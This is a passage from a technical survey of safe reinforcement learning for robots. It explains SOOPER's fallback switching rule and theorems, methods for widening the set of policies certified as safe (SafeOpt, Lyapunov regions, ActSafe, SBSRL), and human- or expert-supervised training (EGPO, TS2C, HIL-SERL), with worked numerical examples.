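| Recovery RL | The estimated risk of its action exceeds a threshold | Recordings that include violations |
| SAILR | Its action would add too much safety cost compared with the fallback | A fallback policy and an estimate of its safety cost |
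| Predictive safety filter | The planner finds no safe plan that begins with its action | A dynamics model with known uncertainty, and limits that a planner can check |
| SOOPER | The cost so far plus a pessimistic estimate of future cost reaches the budget | An initial set of plausible models and a fallback that stays within the budget under all of them |

### SOOPER's switching rule

Wendl and colleagues propose SOOPER (Safe Online Optimism for Pessimistic Expansion in RL), a method for improving a starting policy from a simulator or logged data. The starting policy also serves as the fallback and does not change during training.

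Before each action on the real system, SOOPER computes

Φ = c_past + γ^t · Q_c(s_t, a_t).

c_past is the discounted safety cost of the episode so far. Q_c is a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the learner takes action a_t and the fallback chooses every later action. If Φ is below the budget d, the learner's action goes ahead. Otherwise the fallback takes over for the rest of the episode.

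The pessimism in Q_c comes from a penalty on uncertainty:

Q_c(s, a) = E[ Σ γ^k ( c(s_k, a_k) + λ_p · σ(s_k, a_k) ) ],

where σ is the dynamics model's epistemic uncertainty and λ_p is the weight on it.

Suppose the budget is 1.0. In the table, all costs are discounted back to the start of the run.

| Cost so far | Predicted future cost | Uncertainty penalty | Φ | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
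| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.9 | Learner |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.1 | Fallback |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.1 | Fallback |

In the second row, the predicted cost is the same as in the first, and the agent switches to the fallback policy only because the model has too little data. If later runs lower the penalty to 0.2, the learner can take the same action. In the third row, the agent has already used half its budget, so it can tolerate less uncertainty. SAILR's test, by contrast, does not account for harm already caused during the run.

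Like any limit on expected cost, this one still allows individual runs to go far over budget. Suppose the cost so far is 0.3, and an action leads with probability 0.9 to a state from which the fallback's expected cost is 0.4, and with probability 0.1 to a state from which it is 3. The average is 0.66, so Φ is 0.96 and the action is allowed. But in the one run in ten that reaches the second state, the expected total is 3.3, more than three times the budget.

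Discounting also loosens the check as the run goes on. With γ = 0.99 and a safety cost of one per collision, the agent could pass the check at step 100 even though it predicts that the fallback will cause two collisions.

### Ending imagined runs at the handover

The switching rule keeps the agent within the budget, but the agent doesn't learn from it. With this rule alone, a learner might propose the same rejected action in every run and never do better than the fallback. SOOPER therefore applies the rule in the imagined runs used to train the learner. Wendl and colleagues explain that an imagined run ends as soon as the fallback would take over, and the learner then receives an estimate of the return that the fallback would earn from that state. This estimate is also pessimistic, since it uses the lowest return under any plausible model.

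In the room with three routes, suppose the fallback always takes the 12-step detour. The learner tries the middle route, and after two steps the rule switches control to the fallback, which needs 14 steps to walk back and take the detour. The imagined return is −2 − 14 = −16, which is worse than the −12 from following the fallback from the start. Completing the middle route would earn −8. The learner therefore gains only if it finds a way through that does not trigger the fallback.

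If the final reward for switching to the fallback were zero, the best plan in this room would be to switch at once, because every further step loses a point. If it were −100, the learner would avoid the fallback even where the fallback was the best option. Earlier methods, including SAILR, leave the designer to tune this number. Setting it to the fallback's estimated return gives the learner roughly what it would receive on the real system. When the model is calibrated, the return on the true dynamics is also guaranteed to be at least as high as the return in the modified problem, because the final reward never exceeds the return the fallback would really get.

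A learner that only maximised this return might still give up on the middle route after one imagined attempt with a return of −16. SOOPER adds a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain. If the bonus for those two steps were 5, the attempt's total would be −11, which is higher than the detour's. The robot would take two steps along the middle route, hand over safely to the fallback policy, and collect data that might let it take a third step next time. The same bonus gradually enlarges the safe policy set.

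Wendl and colleagues tested the effect of ending the runs by removing that step and keeping the switching rule. Without it, the agent continued to incur high safety costs in two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and driving a race car. When the runs were ended, costs fell, and the agent used the fallback less and less over training. The modified problem contains no constraint, so SOOPER does not need a Lagrange multiplier. A version that combined the same switching rule with CRPO, an ordinary constrained algorithm, was also safe, but it learned more slowly and performed worse.

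### The safety theorem

Write π̄_n for the combined policy that runs in episode n, with the learner acting until the fallback takes over. Under the assumptions below, Wendl and colleagues prove that

P( J_c(π̄_n) ≤ d for every episode n = 1, …, N ) ≥ 1 − δ.

With δ = 0.05, there is at least a 95% chance that all N policies across training have an expected safety cost within the budget.

The proof follows the run step by step:

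1. At the start, the fallback's expected cost is within the budget under every plausible model. If the rule rejects the learner's first action, handing over is therefore safe.
2. Each accepted action has Φ below d. Since Φ includes the fallback's cost from the next state onwards, the agent can still afford to hand over after that action.
3. If the rule rejects the next action, the fallback takes over from a state whose expected cost the previous check already covered.
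4. If the rule never rejects an action, the accumulated cost has stayed below d on average, so the run meets the constraint without the fallback.

The argument resembles the one for Learning Model Predictive Control, except that the fallback replaces the old plan. It holds for any learner, however badly trained, because the rule checks every action before the robot carries it out.

### The regret theorem

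A policy that always used the fallback would be safe too, so Wendl and colleagues also prove that SOOPER improves. Let π* be the best feasible policy. The cumulative regret satisfies

R(N) = Σ [ J_r(π*) − J_r(π̄_n) ] ≤ O( Γ^(7/2) · √N ), summed over the N episodes.

Γ is the maximal information gain, the most that roughly N log N observations could reveal about the dynamics. If Γ were constant, the average regret per episode would shrink in proportion to 1/√N, so a hundred times as many episodes would cut it to a tenth. But Γ grows with N, and the average regret is guaranteed to approach zero only if Γ grows more slowly than N^(1/7). This condition holds for very smooth dynamics but can fail for rougher ones.

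The theorem holds because each episode reduces uncertainty. The best feasible policy is safe, so if the agent tried to follow it, the rule would reject its actions only because of this uncertainty. As the uncertainty falls, the rule switches to the fallback less often.

This shows where learning ends up but gives little idea of how long it takes. The bound also contains a very large constant. The proof requires a fallback whose actions are somewhat random, and the constant grows rapidly as that randomness decreases. For a single action between −1 and 1, chosen with a standard deviation of 0.2, the constant alone exceeds 10^20, so a team cannot use the bound to decide whether 200 episodes will be enough.

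### How realistic the assumptions are

Both theorems require a model that is well calibrated in every episode. If the true dynamics lie outside the uncertainty bands, Q_c can be too low, and the rule may allow actions after which switching to the fallback policy is no longer safe.

The guarantee also fails if the designer underestimates the constants behind these bands, which help to determine the penalty weight in the theory:

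λ_p = C · γ/(1 − γ) · (1 + √m) · β / σ_noise,

where C is a bound that is at least as large as the highest safety cost per step, m is the number of state variables, β is the width of the bands and σ_noise is the standard deviation of the noise. With C = 1, γ = 0.99, m = 4, β = 2 and σ_noise = 0.1, the weight is 5,940. An uncertainty of 0.001, a hundredth of the noise, would then add about 5.9 to the predicted cost in a single step. With a budget of 1.0, the fallback would take over immediately.

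In practice, λ_p is a setting to tune. When Wendl and colleagues raised it on the cart-and-pole task, the agent kept to the constraint more consistently but performed worse.

The theory also treats the reward and safety cost as known functions. Wendl and colleagues show how to extend the proofs to learned functions by adding the uncertainty in the predicted cost to the cost itself. This also requires a calibrated cost model, which is hard to obtain from demonstrations without collisions.

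The proofs use Assumption 4, which concerns the fallback, in two ways. First, they rely on the fallback's expected cost from the starting state being at most the budget d under every plausible model. If this cost is 0.4, 0.6 and 1.2 under three plausible models and the budget is 1.0, the fallback fails the test, even if 1.2 is unlikely. The team then has to collect more data or find a more cautious fallback. For their simulated tasks, Wendl and colleagues trained fallbacks in simulators with varied physical properties and added a penalty to the safety cost wherever the simulators' predictions of the next state differed.

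The second use compares the fallback with the best feasible policy:

V_c(s) under the fallback ≤ V_c(s) under π*, for every state s.

The fallback policy's expected safety cost must be no higher than the best policy's, even in states that only the best policy would visit. One passage in the proof mentions this condition only for starting states, but the proof uses it throughout the run, and the accompanying remark gives the condition for all states.

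This is a much stronger requirement than being safe from the start, and a sensible fallback can easily fail to meet it. Suppose the budget is 0.05 collisions per run, and the room's fallback never collides when it takes the detour but has a 10% chance of a collision if it turns round halfway along the middle route. SOOPER will hand over to the fallback before the robot gets halfway, even though staying on the middle route would cause a collision in only 2% of runs. More data will not change this, because the estimate of the fallback's risk is already correct.

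The safety theorem doesn't depend on this second part. Wendl and colleagues explain that SOOPER still converges without it, but only to the best policy from which the fallback can always take over safely. In this room, that may mean the robot never stops taking the detour.

### Replacing Gaussian processes with ensembles

The experiments use ensembles of neural networks instead of the theory's Gaussian processes, and use the standard deviation of the networks' predictions as the uncertainty σ. This lets SOOPER control robots with many joints and learn from images, but the calibration theorem no longer applies.

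The theory also assumes that the learner finds the best policy for the modified problem, but in practice the learner makes a fixed number of updates. A neural network estimates Q_c, with no guarantee that its estimate is high enough. If the true value of Φ is 1.05 and the network underestimates it by 0.1, the rule allows the action.

Wendl and colleagues found the ensemble's uncertainty reliable in practice, and their experiments support this on the tasks they tried. But once the networks replace the Gaussian processes, the theorem no longer guarantees safety during learning, though it explains the safety observed in the experiments.

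### Experiments in simulation

Wendl and colleagues first tested whether SOOPER could transfer a policy safely when the dynamics changed. In three of the five tasks, a simulated walker, a humanoid and a cart with a pole each had to stay within limits on their joints or position. In the fourth, a robot moved towards goals among hazards, and the fifth used a race car. The researchers trained each fallback policy under altered dynamics and then let SOOPER learn under the true ones. For example, the race car's training simulator left out the interaction between tyres and road.

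The researchers compared SOOPER with SAILR and with two standard constrained algorithms, a primal-dual method and CRPO, that don't guarantee safety during learning. All four methods started from the same policy. The researchers repeated each experiment with five random seeds and recorded the highest safety cost during training, averaged over batches of 128 runs. SOOPER stayed within the safety budget on all five tasks. The other methods sometimes exceeded it, and where they didn't, SOOPER improved on the starting policy at least as much as they did.

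The recorded costs are averages over 128 runs, so they test the expected-cost constraint but don't show how bad the worst runs were. They are also undiscounted, which makes them a stricter test than the theorem's discounted cost for the same budget.

In a version of the cart-and-pole task where the agent saw only three small greyscale images at a time, SOOPER was the only method that met the constraint throughout learning, and it came close to the best possible performance. However, it used an image encoder that the researchers had already trained along with the starting policy.

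To test SOOPER with logged data, the researchers collected 2 million transitions from a Safety Gym navigation task and trained a cautious policy offline, using MOPO with a primal-dual method for the constraint. SOOPER then improved on this policy online, outperforming the other methods while staying within the budget. Most teams have far less demonstration data than this.

The same navigation task shows why the fallback should be good at the task as well as safe. Wendl and colleagues halved the radius of the goal, which made it harder to find. An agent whose fallback only braked the robot met the constraint but learned more slowly than one whose fallback had learned to reach the larger goal. Agents that trained their own policy from scratch failed to learn the task in 200 episodes, even with a skilled fallback. An imperfect demonstrator's knowledge of the task is therefore useful both for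 initializing the learner's policy and for building the fallback.

On another navigation task, SOOPER reached optimal performance within the budget from each of three starting policies that differed in how cautious they were. It also stayed within the budget on all five tasks, without losing performance, when uniform random noise of up to 0.25 was added to actions that ranged from −1 to 1. This noise breaks SOOPER's assumption that noise is Gaussian and is added to the next state.

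### Experiments on a real race car

The hardware test used a remote-controlled car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. SOOPER set the steering and throttle 60 times a second, despite delays in the controls and in the cameras that tracked the car. It began with a policy from a simulator. After training on the real car, SOOPER earned about twice as much reward as that starting policy, on average over five seeds, and it met the safety constraint throughout.

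A second test started with 25,000 transitions logged on the real car, which took about ten minutes to collect. The researchers trained a cautious policy offline on this data, and SOOPER again improved on it within the constraint. This is closer to what a team with a modest set of recordings could do. However, the recordings came from the simulator-trained policy, so a usable controller already existed.

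The definition of safety in these tests is fairly lenient. The cost of hitting a tyre was proportional to the car's kinetic energy, so halving the speed of a collision cut its cost to a quarter. The car could therefore touch a tyre gently and stay within the budget. That is reasonable for a small car and rubber tyres, but the same budget would also allow gentle collisions with people if they were the obstacles.

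### How a fallback fails

A fallback that takes over in nearly every run is a sign of trouble. The robot is safe, but it behaves much like its starting policy and collects little new data. This can happen because λ_p is too high or because the fallback itself uses most of the budget. If the fallback's predicted cost at the start is 0.95 and the budget is 1.0, an uncertainty penalty of 0.05 is enough to trigger the switch.

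To diagnose this, an engineer can count the handovers per episode and record the terms of Φ at each one. A falling count suggests the learner is finding behaviour that doesn't trigger the fallback. If the count stays high and the uncertainty penalty dominates, the agent needs more data or a lower weight on that penalty. If the predicted cost dominates, more data may not help, and the agent probably needs a better fallback.

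A more dangerous failure occurs when the fallback takes over in a state it cannot handle. Suppose a walking robot's fallback learned from slow, careful demonstrations and was safe in every recorded trial, but none of those trials began with the robot running. The learner then discovers how to run and hands over control at full speed, and the fallback responds with a small step that makes the robot fall.

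Imperfect demonstrations make this failure more likely. A cloned policy has the least data on recovering from unfamiliar states, which are where a learner will hand control to it. In theory, SOOPER's uncertainty penalty addresses this by forcing an earlier handover. But if the penalty is based on disagreement within an ensemble, it could be too small, because five networks trained on slow walking might all predict that the fallback will work well at running speed.

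The main sign of this problem is that the actual safety cost after handovers is higher than predicted. Before the learner begins, a team can check for this by starting the fallback policy from deliberately awkward states, such as higher speeds or positions closer to an obstacle. The first tests should be in a simulator. Tests on the real robot should begin with small changes to the starting state, with a person ready to stop the run.

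## Widening the set of policies known to be safe

A fallback policy lets the agent try new behaviour without exceeding the safety budget, but the agent also needs an incentive to try it. An agent that must be safe in every episode can run only policies it can already show to be safe. The best policy may not be one of them, and the data needed to show that it is safe may come from states where the agent earns little reward.

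### Exploitation, exploration and expansion

The safe policy set contains the policies whose safety cost stays within the budget under all dynamics consistent with the data. In the room with three routes, suppose the set at first contains only the detour and small variations on it. The middle route is actually within the budget of 0.05 collisions per run, but some plausible models predict a rate of 0.08, so the robot is not allowed to take it.

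The robot can exploit by taking the detour again, for a return of −12. It can explore by cutting a corner of the detour, which might take 11 steps or 13. It can also walk to the entrance of the middle route, turn back and then take the detour. That run takes 16 steps, but it shows how the robot moves on that part of the floor, and better predictions there may bring the worst plausible collision rate below 0.05. Researchers call this expansion because its purpose is to enlarge the safe policy set.

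An agent that seeks only reward never makes the 16-step trip. Optimism doesn't help, because the agent already knows how long the trip takes and so can't assume it is shorter. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) raises this objection to optimism and to Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a plausible model at random and acts as if it were true. Yet three such trips would take only 12 steps more than three detours, and the robot would make up that loss in three runs, because the middle route saves four steps per run.

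SOOPER encourages such trips by adding an uncertainty bonus to the reward. Other methods treat expanding the safe set as a goal in its own right.

### SafeOpt

The idea comes from safe Bayesian optimisation, which tunes a controller's settings by trial and error. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues introduced one such algorithm, SafeOpt, in 2015. These methods use a Gaussian process to predict the results of each setting from the settings tried so far. They try only settings they can certify as safe, and they choose some whose results are uncertain in order to widen the certified range.

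Suppose the only setting is the robot's speed, and each extra 0.1 m/s adds at most 0.01 collisions per run. At 1.0 m/s the predicted rate is 0.02 collisions per run, but the true rate could be as high as 0.04. With a budget of 0.05, the robot may go up to 1.1 m/s. If more runs at 1.0 m/s lower the worst plausible rate to 0.025, the robot may go up to 1.25 m/s, and measurements at that speed can extend the range again.

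With high probability, every setting that SafeOpt tries on the real system is safe. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, cite its use to tune a quadrotor's flight controller, but note that the resulting policy suits only one task and that someone has to reset the system between trials. Wendl and colleagues add that this approach typically ignores how one state leads to the next, so it learns nothing from the individual steps of a run. It also can tune only a handful of parameters, whereas even a small neural network has over a thousand weights.

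### Certifying a region by stability

Berkenkamp and colleagues instead use a dynamics model and define safety as the ability to recover. Their method relies on a Lyapunov function v(x), which is zero at the goal state and positive everywhere else. If every step in the region where v ≤ c lowers v, an agent that starts in that region stays there and eventually reaches the goal, like a marble settling at the bottom of a bowl.

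The agent has to show that v decreases under every plausible model. If v(x) = x² and the goal is x = 0, then v is 4 at x = 2. If the model predicts a next state between 1.7 and 2.1, v could rise to 4.41, so the agent cannot certify x = 2. If more data narrow the range to between 1.85 and 1.95, the next value of v is less than 3.81, so v must decrease.

The algorithm alternates between two steps. It first looks for a policy that performs well and finds the largest region it can certify for that policy. It then takes the most uncertain action that is sure to keep the system inside the region, and updates the model. The current policy is the fallback, because it can return the system to the goal from anywhere in the region.

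Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the certified region always lies within the truly safe region and no experiment takes the system outside that safe region. They also prove that, after finitely many measurements, an idealised version of their method explores at least as much as an agent that started in the same region and knew each certified action's effect on v to within a small error.

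This requires a suitable Lyapunov function, a starting policy that is stable near the goal, and a check at every point of a grid over the state space. With 100 grid points per variable, a pendulum with two variables needs 10,000 checks, and a robot with seven variables needs 10^14. The proof of full exploration also assumes that the agent can reach any state in the region, which Wendl and colleagues say relies on a manual reset at every step.

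In a simulation, the agent started with a pendulum model that had too low a mass and no friction. After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown and control had improved greatly, and the pendulum never fell. But the uncertainty bands were narrower than the theory prescribes, so the high-probability condition applied to each state separately, not to all states at once.

### Keeping a way back to a known region

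*Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) avoids the grid by planning. It assumes a region in which a known fallback policy can always keep the system safe. Before each step outside this region, the agent must have a plan to return to it. For every step of the plan, the agent computes an ellipsoid that contains the system's state under all plausible models. Each ellipsoid must lie within the limits, and the last must lie inside the original region. If the agent finds no new plan, it completes the old one and switches to the fallback policy.

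With probability at least 1 − δ, the system stays within its limits at every time step, which is a stronger guarantee than a limit on expected cost. The known region does not grow, but a better model produces smaller ellipsoids, so the agent can make longer trips. However, the agent has to solve an optimisation problem at every step, and the method doesn't guarantee good final performance. Koller and colleagues also admit that a suitable region and fallback are hard to find for general systems.

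In Koller and colleagues' tests on a simulated pendulum, the planning horizon limited exploration. With a horizon of one, the agent could go only one step outside the region and soon stopped learning much. With a horizon of five, the last ellipsoid was often too large to fit inside the region. The agent gathered the most information with a horizon of four. Longer horizons started slowly but overtook shorter ones once the model had improved, so they suggest lengthening the horizon during learning.

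### ActSafe: gather information first

ActSafe again works with whole policies. In the first phase, it ignores reward and runs the policy in the safe set whose trajectory passes through the most epistemic uncertainty, then updates the model. After a fixed number of episodes, it switches to maximising reward within the enlarged safe set.

In theory, a new policy π joins the set if some policy π′ already in it satisfies

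P(π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ d.

P(π′) is the highest safety cost of π′ under any plausible model, and D bounds how much the cost could change because π acts differently from π′. Suppose the limit d is 1.0, P is 0.8 and D is 0.3. The total is 1.1, so π stays out of the safe set. If new data lower P to 0.7, the total falls to 1.0 and π can be added. Data reduce P but not D, so the agent can reach a very different policy only through a chain of intermediate ones.

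These steps can be tiny. For example, with ten-step runs, a safety cost of at most 1 per step, a noise standard deviation of 0.1 and Lipschitz constants (limits on how fast the dynamics and the cost can change) of 1, changing every action by 0.001 makes D about 1, which would use the entire budget. The practical version drops this rule and checks each policy's cost directly under the models in an ensemble.

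As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, ActSafe is safe in every episode, and that it ends up with a policy close to the best one reachable in a given number of expansions. However, the bound on the number of episodes grows with the sixth power of the episode length. For 100-step episodes, that factor alone is a trillion. The first phase can also have very low returns, which matters if the robot is supposed to do useful work while it learns.

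With Gaussian process models, ActSafe incurred no safety cost while learning about a simulated pendulum and a pole on a cart, whereas a version that planned with the average prediction did. On the pendulum, ActSafe's caution led to a lower final reward than the unsafe methods achieved.

For tasks with camera images, As and colleagues used neural networks and allowed 200,000 steps of data collection in which safety did not count. ActSafe then had far fewer violations than LAMBDA and Constrained Policy Optimization, with slightly lower returns than LAMBDA. It also did much better than a reward-only version on three navigation tasks with sparse rewards. The navigation result supports gathering information, but it is weaker evidence for expanding the set of policies known to be safe, since the reward-only agent may have failed simply because it rarely found any reward to learn from.

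### Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning

Finding a policy's worst cost over all plausible models is usually intractable, so practical methods approximate it. Vignola and colleagues replace the infinite set with a finite sample. Their method, SBSRL, also replaces the separate information-gathering phase with a requirement on each run:

1. Before learning, draw M complete dynamics models at random from a Gaussian process that represents the prior knowledge.
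2. After each episode, clip every model wherever it leaves the uncertainty band around the data.
3. Among the policies that meet two conditions, choose the one with the highest return under the average model. Its safety cost must be at most d − Δ in all M models, where Δ is a safety margin. The total epistemic uncertainty along its predicted run must also reach a minimum.
4. Run the policy, add the data and go back to step 2.
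5. When no policy meets both conditions, drop the uncertainty requirement and return the best policy that meets the safety condition.

As with LAMBDA, the safety test uses the policy's highest predicted cost across the models. If the budget is 1.0 and the margin is 0.1, a policy with a predicted cost of 0.95 in one model fails, however low its predicted cost is in the others.

The safety proof assumes that at least one of the M models is close to the real dynamics everywhere. The agent doesn't know which one, so it has to satisfy the safety constraint under all of them, and the margin covers the remaining difference between the close model and the real dynamics. Under this assumption, Vignola and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, every policy the agent runs during training has an expected safety cost within the budget.

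### Why the agent can stop when no run is informative enough

The uncertainty requirement changes the agent's choice only when the policy with the highest predicted return would teach it too little. Suppose the minimum is 1.0. If that policy passes through a total uncertainty of 1.4, the agent runs it. If the total has fallen to 0.6, the agent must choose a policy with a lower predicted return that meets the minimum, such as the trip to the entrance of the middle route. Unlike a bonus, a minimum doesn't require deciding how many reward points a unit of uncertainty is worth.

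Eventually, every policy that passes the safety check has uncertainty below the minimum of 1.0. There are still policies to choose from, because those that were certifiably safe at the start still pass. Vignola and colleagues set the minimum so that, below it, a policy's predicted return is within ε/2 of its true return. With ε = 1, suppose the best two policies have predicted returns of −8.0 and −8.4. The first must earn at least −8.5 and the second at most −7.9, so choosing the first loses at most 0.6. In general, choosing the policy with the highest predicted return loses at most ε.

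This happens after a finite number of episodes, but halving ε at least quadruples the bound on that number. As with ActSafe, the bound also grows roughly with the sixth power of the episode length.

### How many models the guarantee needs

Let δ be the permitted probability that none of the models is close to the truth, and m the number of state variables. A sufficient number of models is

M ≥ log δ / log(1 − exp(−m(B²/2 + φ))).

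B bounds how far the real dynamics can differ from the prior model, measured in terms of the kernel. For each state variable, a randomly drawn function stays within the required distance ζ of the prior model everywhere with probability e^(−φ), where φ is the small-ball exponent. With B = 1, φ = 2 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives these values.

| State variables | Models needed | Guaranteed chance that 30 models include a close one |
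|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 92% |
| 2 | 444 | 18% |
| 4 | about 66,000 | 0.1% |

The exponent of 2 is also generous. The safety margin is

Δ = ζ · √m · T² · C / σ_noise,

where T is the episode length and C is the highest possible safety cost per step. With one variable, 100-step runs, C = 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, keeping the margin down to 1 requires ζ = 0.00001. A random function stays that close to the prior model only if the prior is already extremely accurate. Otherwise φ is far above 2, and M grows exponentially with it.

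In practice, Vignola and colleagues used 30 models with Gaussian processes and five with neural networks. In their main Gaussian process experiments, they also drew a new prediction at every step instead of following one model through the run, a procedure the proof does not cover. They state that the theorem does not apply to the network version, because nothing guarantees that one of the five networks is close to the truth.

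A small sample of models can still be safe. A policy that passes the check is safe whenever at least one model does not underestimate its cost, even if that model is otherwise inaccurate. The formula covers the worst case, and a few varied models may include a sufficiently pessimistic one much more often than it implies. But the evidence for that comes from experiments, not the theorem.

### Results in simulation and on a race car

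Using Gaussian processes, SBSRL satisfied the constraint in every episode of the pendulum and cart-pole tasks, over five repetitions, and came close to optimal performance. A version that enforced the constraint only in the average model violated it on both tasks. On the pendulum, SBSRL also learned faster than ActSafe did with an initial phase of three or five episodes.

The minimum uncertainty needed tuning because its theoretical value is hard to estimate. If it was too high, no policy could meet it after a few episodes, and the agent then tried only to maximize reward. If it was too low, learning took longer.

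The researchers tested the network version on five simulated tasks, including a humanoid and a four-legged robot. They trained five starting models offline for each task and ran five repetitions from each. SBSRL stayed within the budget throughout training and earned more reward than SOOPER. A version that averaged the networks' cost estimates performed about as well at the tasks but did not consistently keep to the constraint. On the cart-and-pole task, using more than five networks kept the agent further below the budget but slightly reduced performance.

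The hardware test used the same race car and tyres as SOOPER's test and also started with 25,000 logged transitions. Over 75 episodes, SBSRL improved on the reward of its starting policy and stayed within the budget. The version that used only the average cost estimate started from the same offline model but had higher safety costs during training. The size of this difference is uncertain because the test was repeated only three times, but the result agrees with the simulations.

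### Which optimum the demonstrations make attainable

SBSRL's near-optimality guarantee covers only the safe policies that are connected, by a continuous path of safe policies, to one the agent could certify at the start. When learning stops, the agent can accurately predict the cost of every certified policy. A slightly different policy has almost the same uncertainty, so the agent can certify it too if it is safe by a sufficient margin. Repeating this argument extends the certified set along the path until it reaches a gap in the path.

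Suppose all the demonstrations pass the tyres on the left and take six seconds, while passing on the right would take five. If the agent gradually shifts the car's path from left to right, some of the policies in between will hit the tyres. The agent can improve the left-hand route as far as possible and still never find the faster route on the right.

The gap between safe policies may close if the car can stop. The policy can then change gradually, staying safe throughout, from driving past on the left to driving past more slowly, standing still, creeping past on the right and driving past on the right at full speed. An aeroplane in flight cannot stop, so its safe policies are more likely to fall into separate groups.

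The required margin can also break a path by excluding one of its policies. With a budget of 0.05, a margin of 0.005 excludes a policy whose safety cost is 0.048, but a margin of 0.001 does not. The smaller margin requires more sampled models and a more accurate final model, which in turn requires more episodes.

This is a limit on what Vignola and colleagues can prove, and SBSRL may sometimes do better. It accepts any policy that passes the check in all its models, so data from the left-hand side might provide enough information about the car to certify the right-hand route. ActSafe's theoretical rule does not allow such a jump, because each new policy must be close to one already in the set.

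Recording different ways of doing the task, even slow ones, can help widen the set of policies known to be safe. One careful demonstration on the right could give the agent a second starting point, if the agent can certify the resulting policy, and may help more than another fifty on the left. The team should train the two starting policies separately, because a single clone trained on both sides could average the steering.

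## Letting a person or a script take over during robot training

SOOPER and SBSRL need a written safety cost and a dynamics model with a known error. A team that wants a robot to plug in a USB cable often has neither. Instead, a person can watch the robot practise, take the controls when something is about to go wrong, and then hand control back. The recorded correction becomes training data.

### What the robot stores and learns from

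*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system of this kind called HIL-SERL. It stores transitions in two buffers. The demonstration buffer starts with 20 to 30 recorded demonstrations, and the learning buffer fills during training. The person's steps during a takeover go into both buffers, while the robot's own steps go only into the learning buffer.

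Each training batch takes half its data from the demonstration buffer and half from the learning buffer, which gives the human steps extra weight. If the demonstration buffer holds 3,000 steps and the learning buffer 30,000, each demonstration step is sampled ten times as often as each step in the learning buffer. HIL-SERL uses the batches to update Q(s, a) and moves the policy towards actions with high Q-values, rather than training it to copy the person.

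Takeovers are useful because they show the robot what to do in states that the demonstrations miss. Someone who plugs in a cable correctly thirty times never shows how to free a plug that has jammed against the edge of the socket. The robot will jam it often, and each takeover then records how to free it. Labelling the states that a behaviour clone reached has the same benefit, but the clone has to reach the bad state first, whereas a person at the controls may be able to stop the robot before it does.

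### How a supervisor can hold the learner back

Peng, Li and colleagues (2021) studied takeovers in *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, using a trained driving policy as the expert. In their method, EGPO, the learner's action goes ahead if the expert would choose it with at least a set probability η. Otherwise the expert acts.

A learner can exploit such a supervisor because it also earns reward while the expert drives. EGPO therefore limits the number of takeovers, using a Lagrange multiplier set by a PID controller. Without this limit, the learner drove straight towards the edge of the road and completed none of its test drives alone.

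With the limit, the learner succeeded on 85% of drives through unfamiliar simulated roads, compared with 86% for the expert and 65% for the best of three constrained algorithms. The learner's safety cost per drive was 0.56, and the expert's was 1.26. When Peng and colleagues used experts that succeeded on only 60% or 30% of drives, the learner received less reward and had a higher safety cost during training.

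They also prove a bound on the risk during training. Let ε be the largest probability that the expert's own action is unsafe, and K the size of the largest set of actions it accepts in any state. Then

expected discounted number of unsafe steps ≤ ε/(1 − γ) · (1 + 1/η + γK/(1 − γ)).

With ε = 0.001, γ = 0.99, η = 0.05 and K = 1, the bound is 12, compared with at most 0.1 for the expert driving alone, so the guarantee is loose. It also depends on a failure rate that a team would have to measure.

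Xue, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations*, explain why this kind of takeover limits the learner. Suppose it would be better to overtake a slow car, but a cautious teacher would stay behind it. The teacher takes over whenever the learner pulls out, so the data never contains a completed overtake, however long training continues.

### Taking over on estimated value

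Xue and colleagues' method, TS2C, allows the learner to disagree with the teacher as long as the disagreement does not cost much. The teacher takes over if

V(s) − E[ Q(s, a) ] > ε,

where V and Q are the teacher's values and a is the learner's action. Suppose the teacher expects a return of 200 from behind the slow car, and ε is 2. If pulling out lowers this to 199, the learner may pull out. If steering towards a barrier lowers it to 150, the teacher takes over. SAILR makes the same kind of comparison with safety costs.

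To estimate Q, Xue and colleagues first let the teacher drive with random noise added to its actions, then train an ensemble of networks on the results. The teacher also takes over when the networks' estimates differ widely. The learner loses some reward just before each takeover, which discourages it from relying on the teacher.

The return of the combined policy is at least

J(teacher) − (1 − β)ε/(1 − γ),

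where β is the share of the disagreement between the two policies that occurs while the teacher is in control. With ε = 0.1, β = 0.2 and γ = 0.99, the combined policy earns at most 8 less than the teacher. For takeovers based on disagreement, Xue and colleagues also prove an upper limit, equal to the teacher's return plus an error term. But that term grows with 1/(1 − γ)², and at γ = 0.99 it will usually exceed the highest possible return. The overtaking example and the experiments are better evidence of a cap than the theorem.

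TS2C can include safety by subtracting w points of reward per unit of safety cost. Its bound on the safety cost during training is then

J_c(teacher) + (1 − β)ε/(w(1 − γ)) + [ J_r(combined) − J_r(teacher) ]/w.

The last term grows as the learner improves. If w is 10 and the combined policy earns 50 more than the teacher, the bound allows five more units of safety cost. A team therefore can't set a safety budget in advance, as it could with SOOPER.

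In the driving simulator, Xue and colleagues tested a good, a medium and a poor teacher. TS2C reached similar performance with all three within 200,000 steps, while EGPO did much worse with the medium and poor teachers. TS2C also had a lower safety cost during training, and its teacher soon rarely took over, whereas EGPO's kept intervening. On three simulated control tasks, TS2C did better than a standard algorithm without a teacher, although EGPO did best on one of them, a pendulum.

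All the teachers in these tests were computer policies. A human teacher would have to drive enough warm-up runs to train the Q-networks. TS2C also needs a reward during training, which is a problem if nobody can measure how well the robot is doing.

### HIL-SERL: workload and results

HIL-SERL gets its reward from a classifier that detects from camera images whether the task is complete. To train the classifier, an operator collects about 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes around five minutes. The operator then records the demonstrations and supervises training with a 3D mouse, usually for 1 to 2.5 hours. On some tasks a person also resets the scene after each attempt.

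The operator takes over often at first and less as the robot improves. Luo and colleagues advise against repeated long takeovers that finish the task, because these make the robot overestimate its values. This probably happens because the robot learns to expect success from states where only the person could have achieved it.

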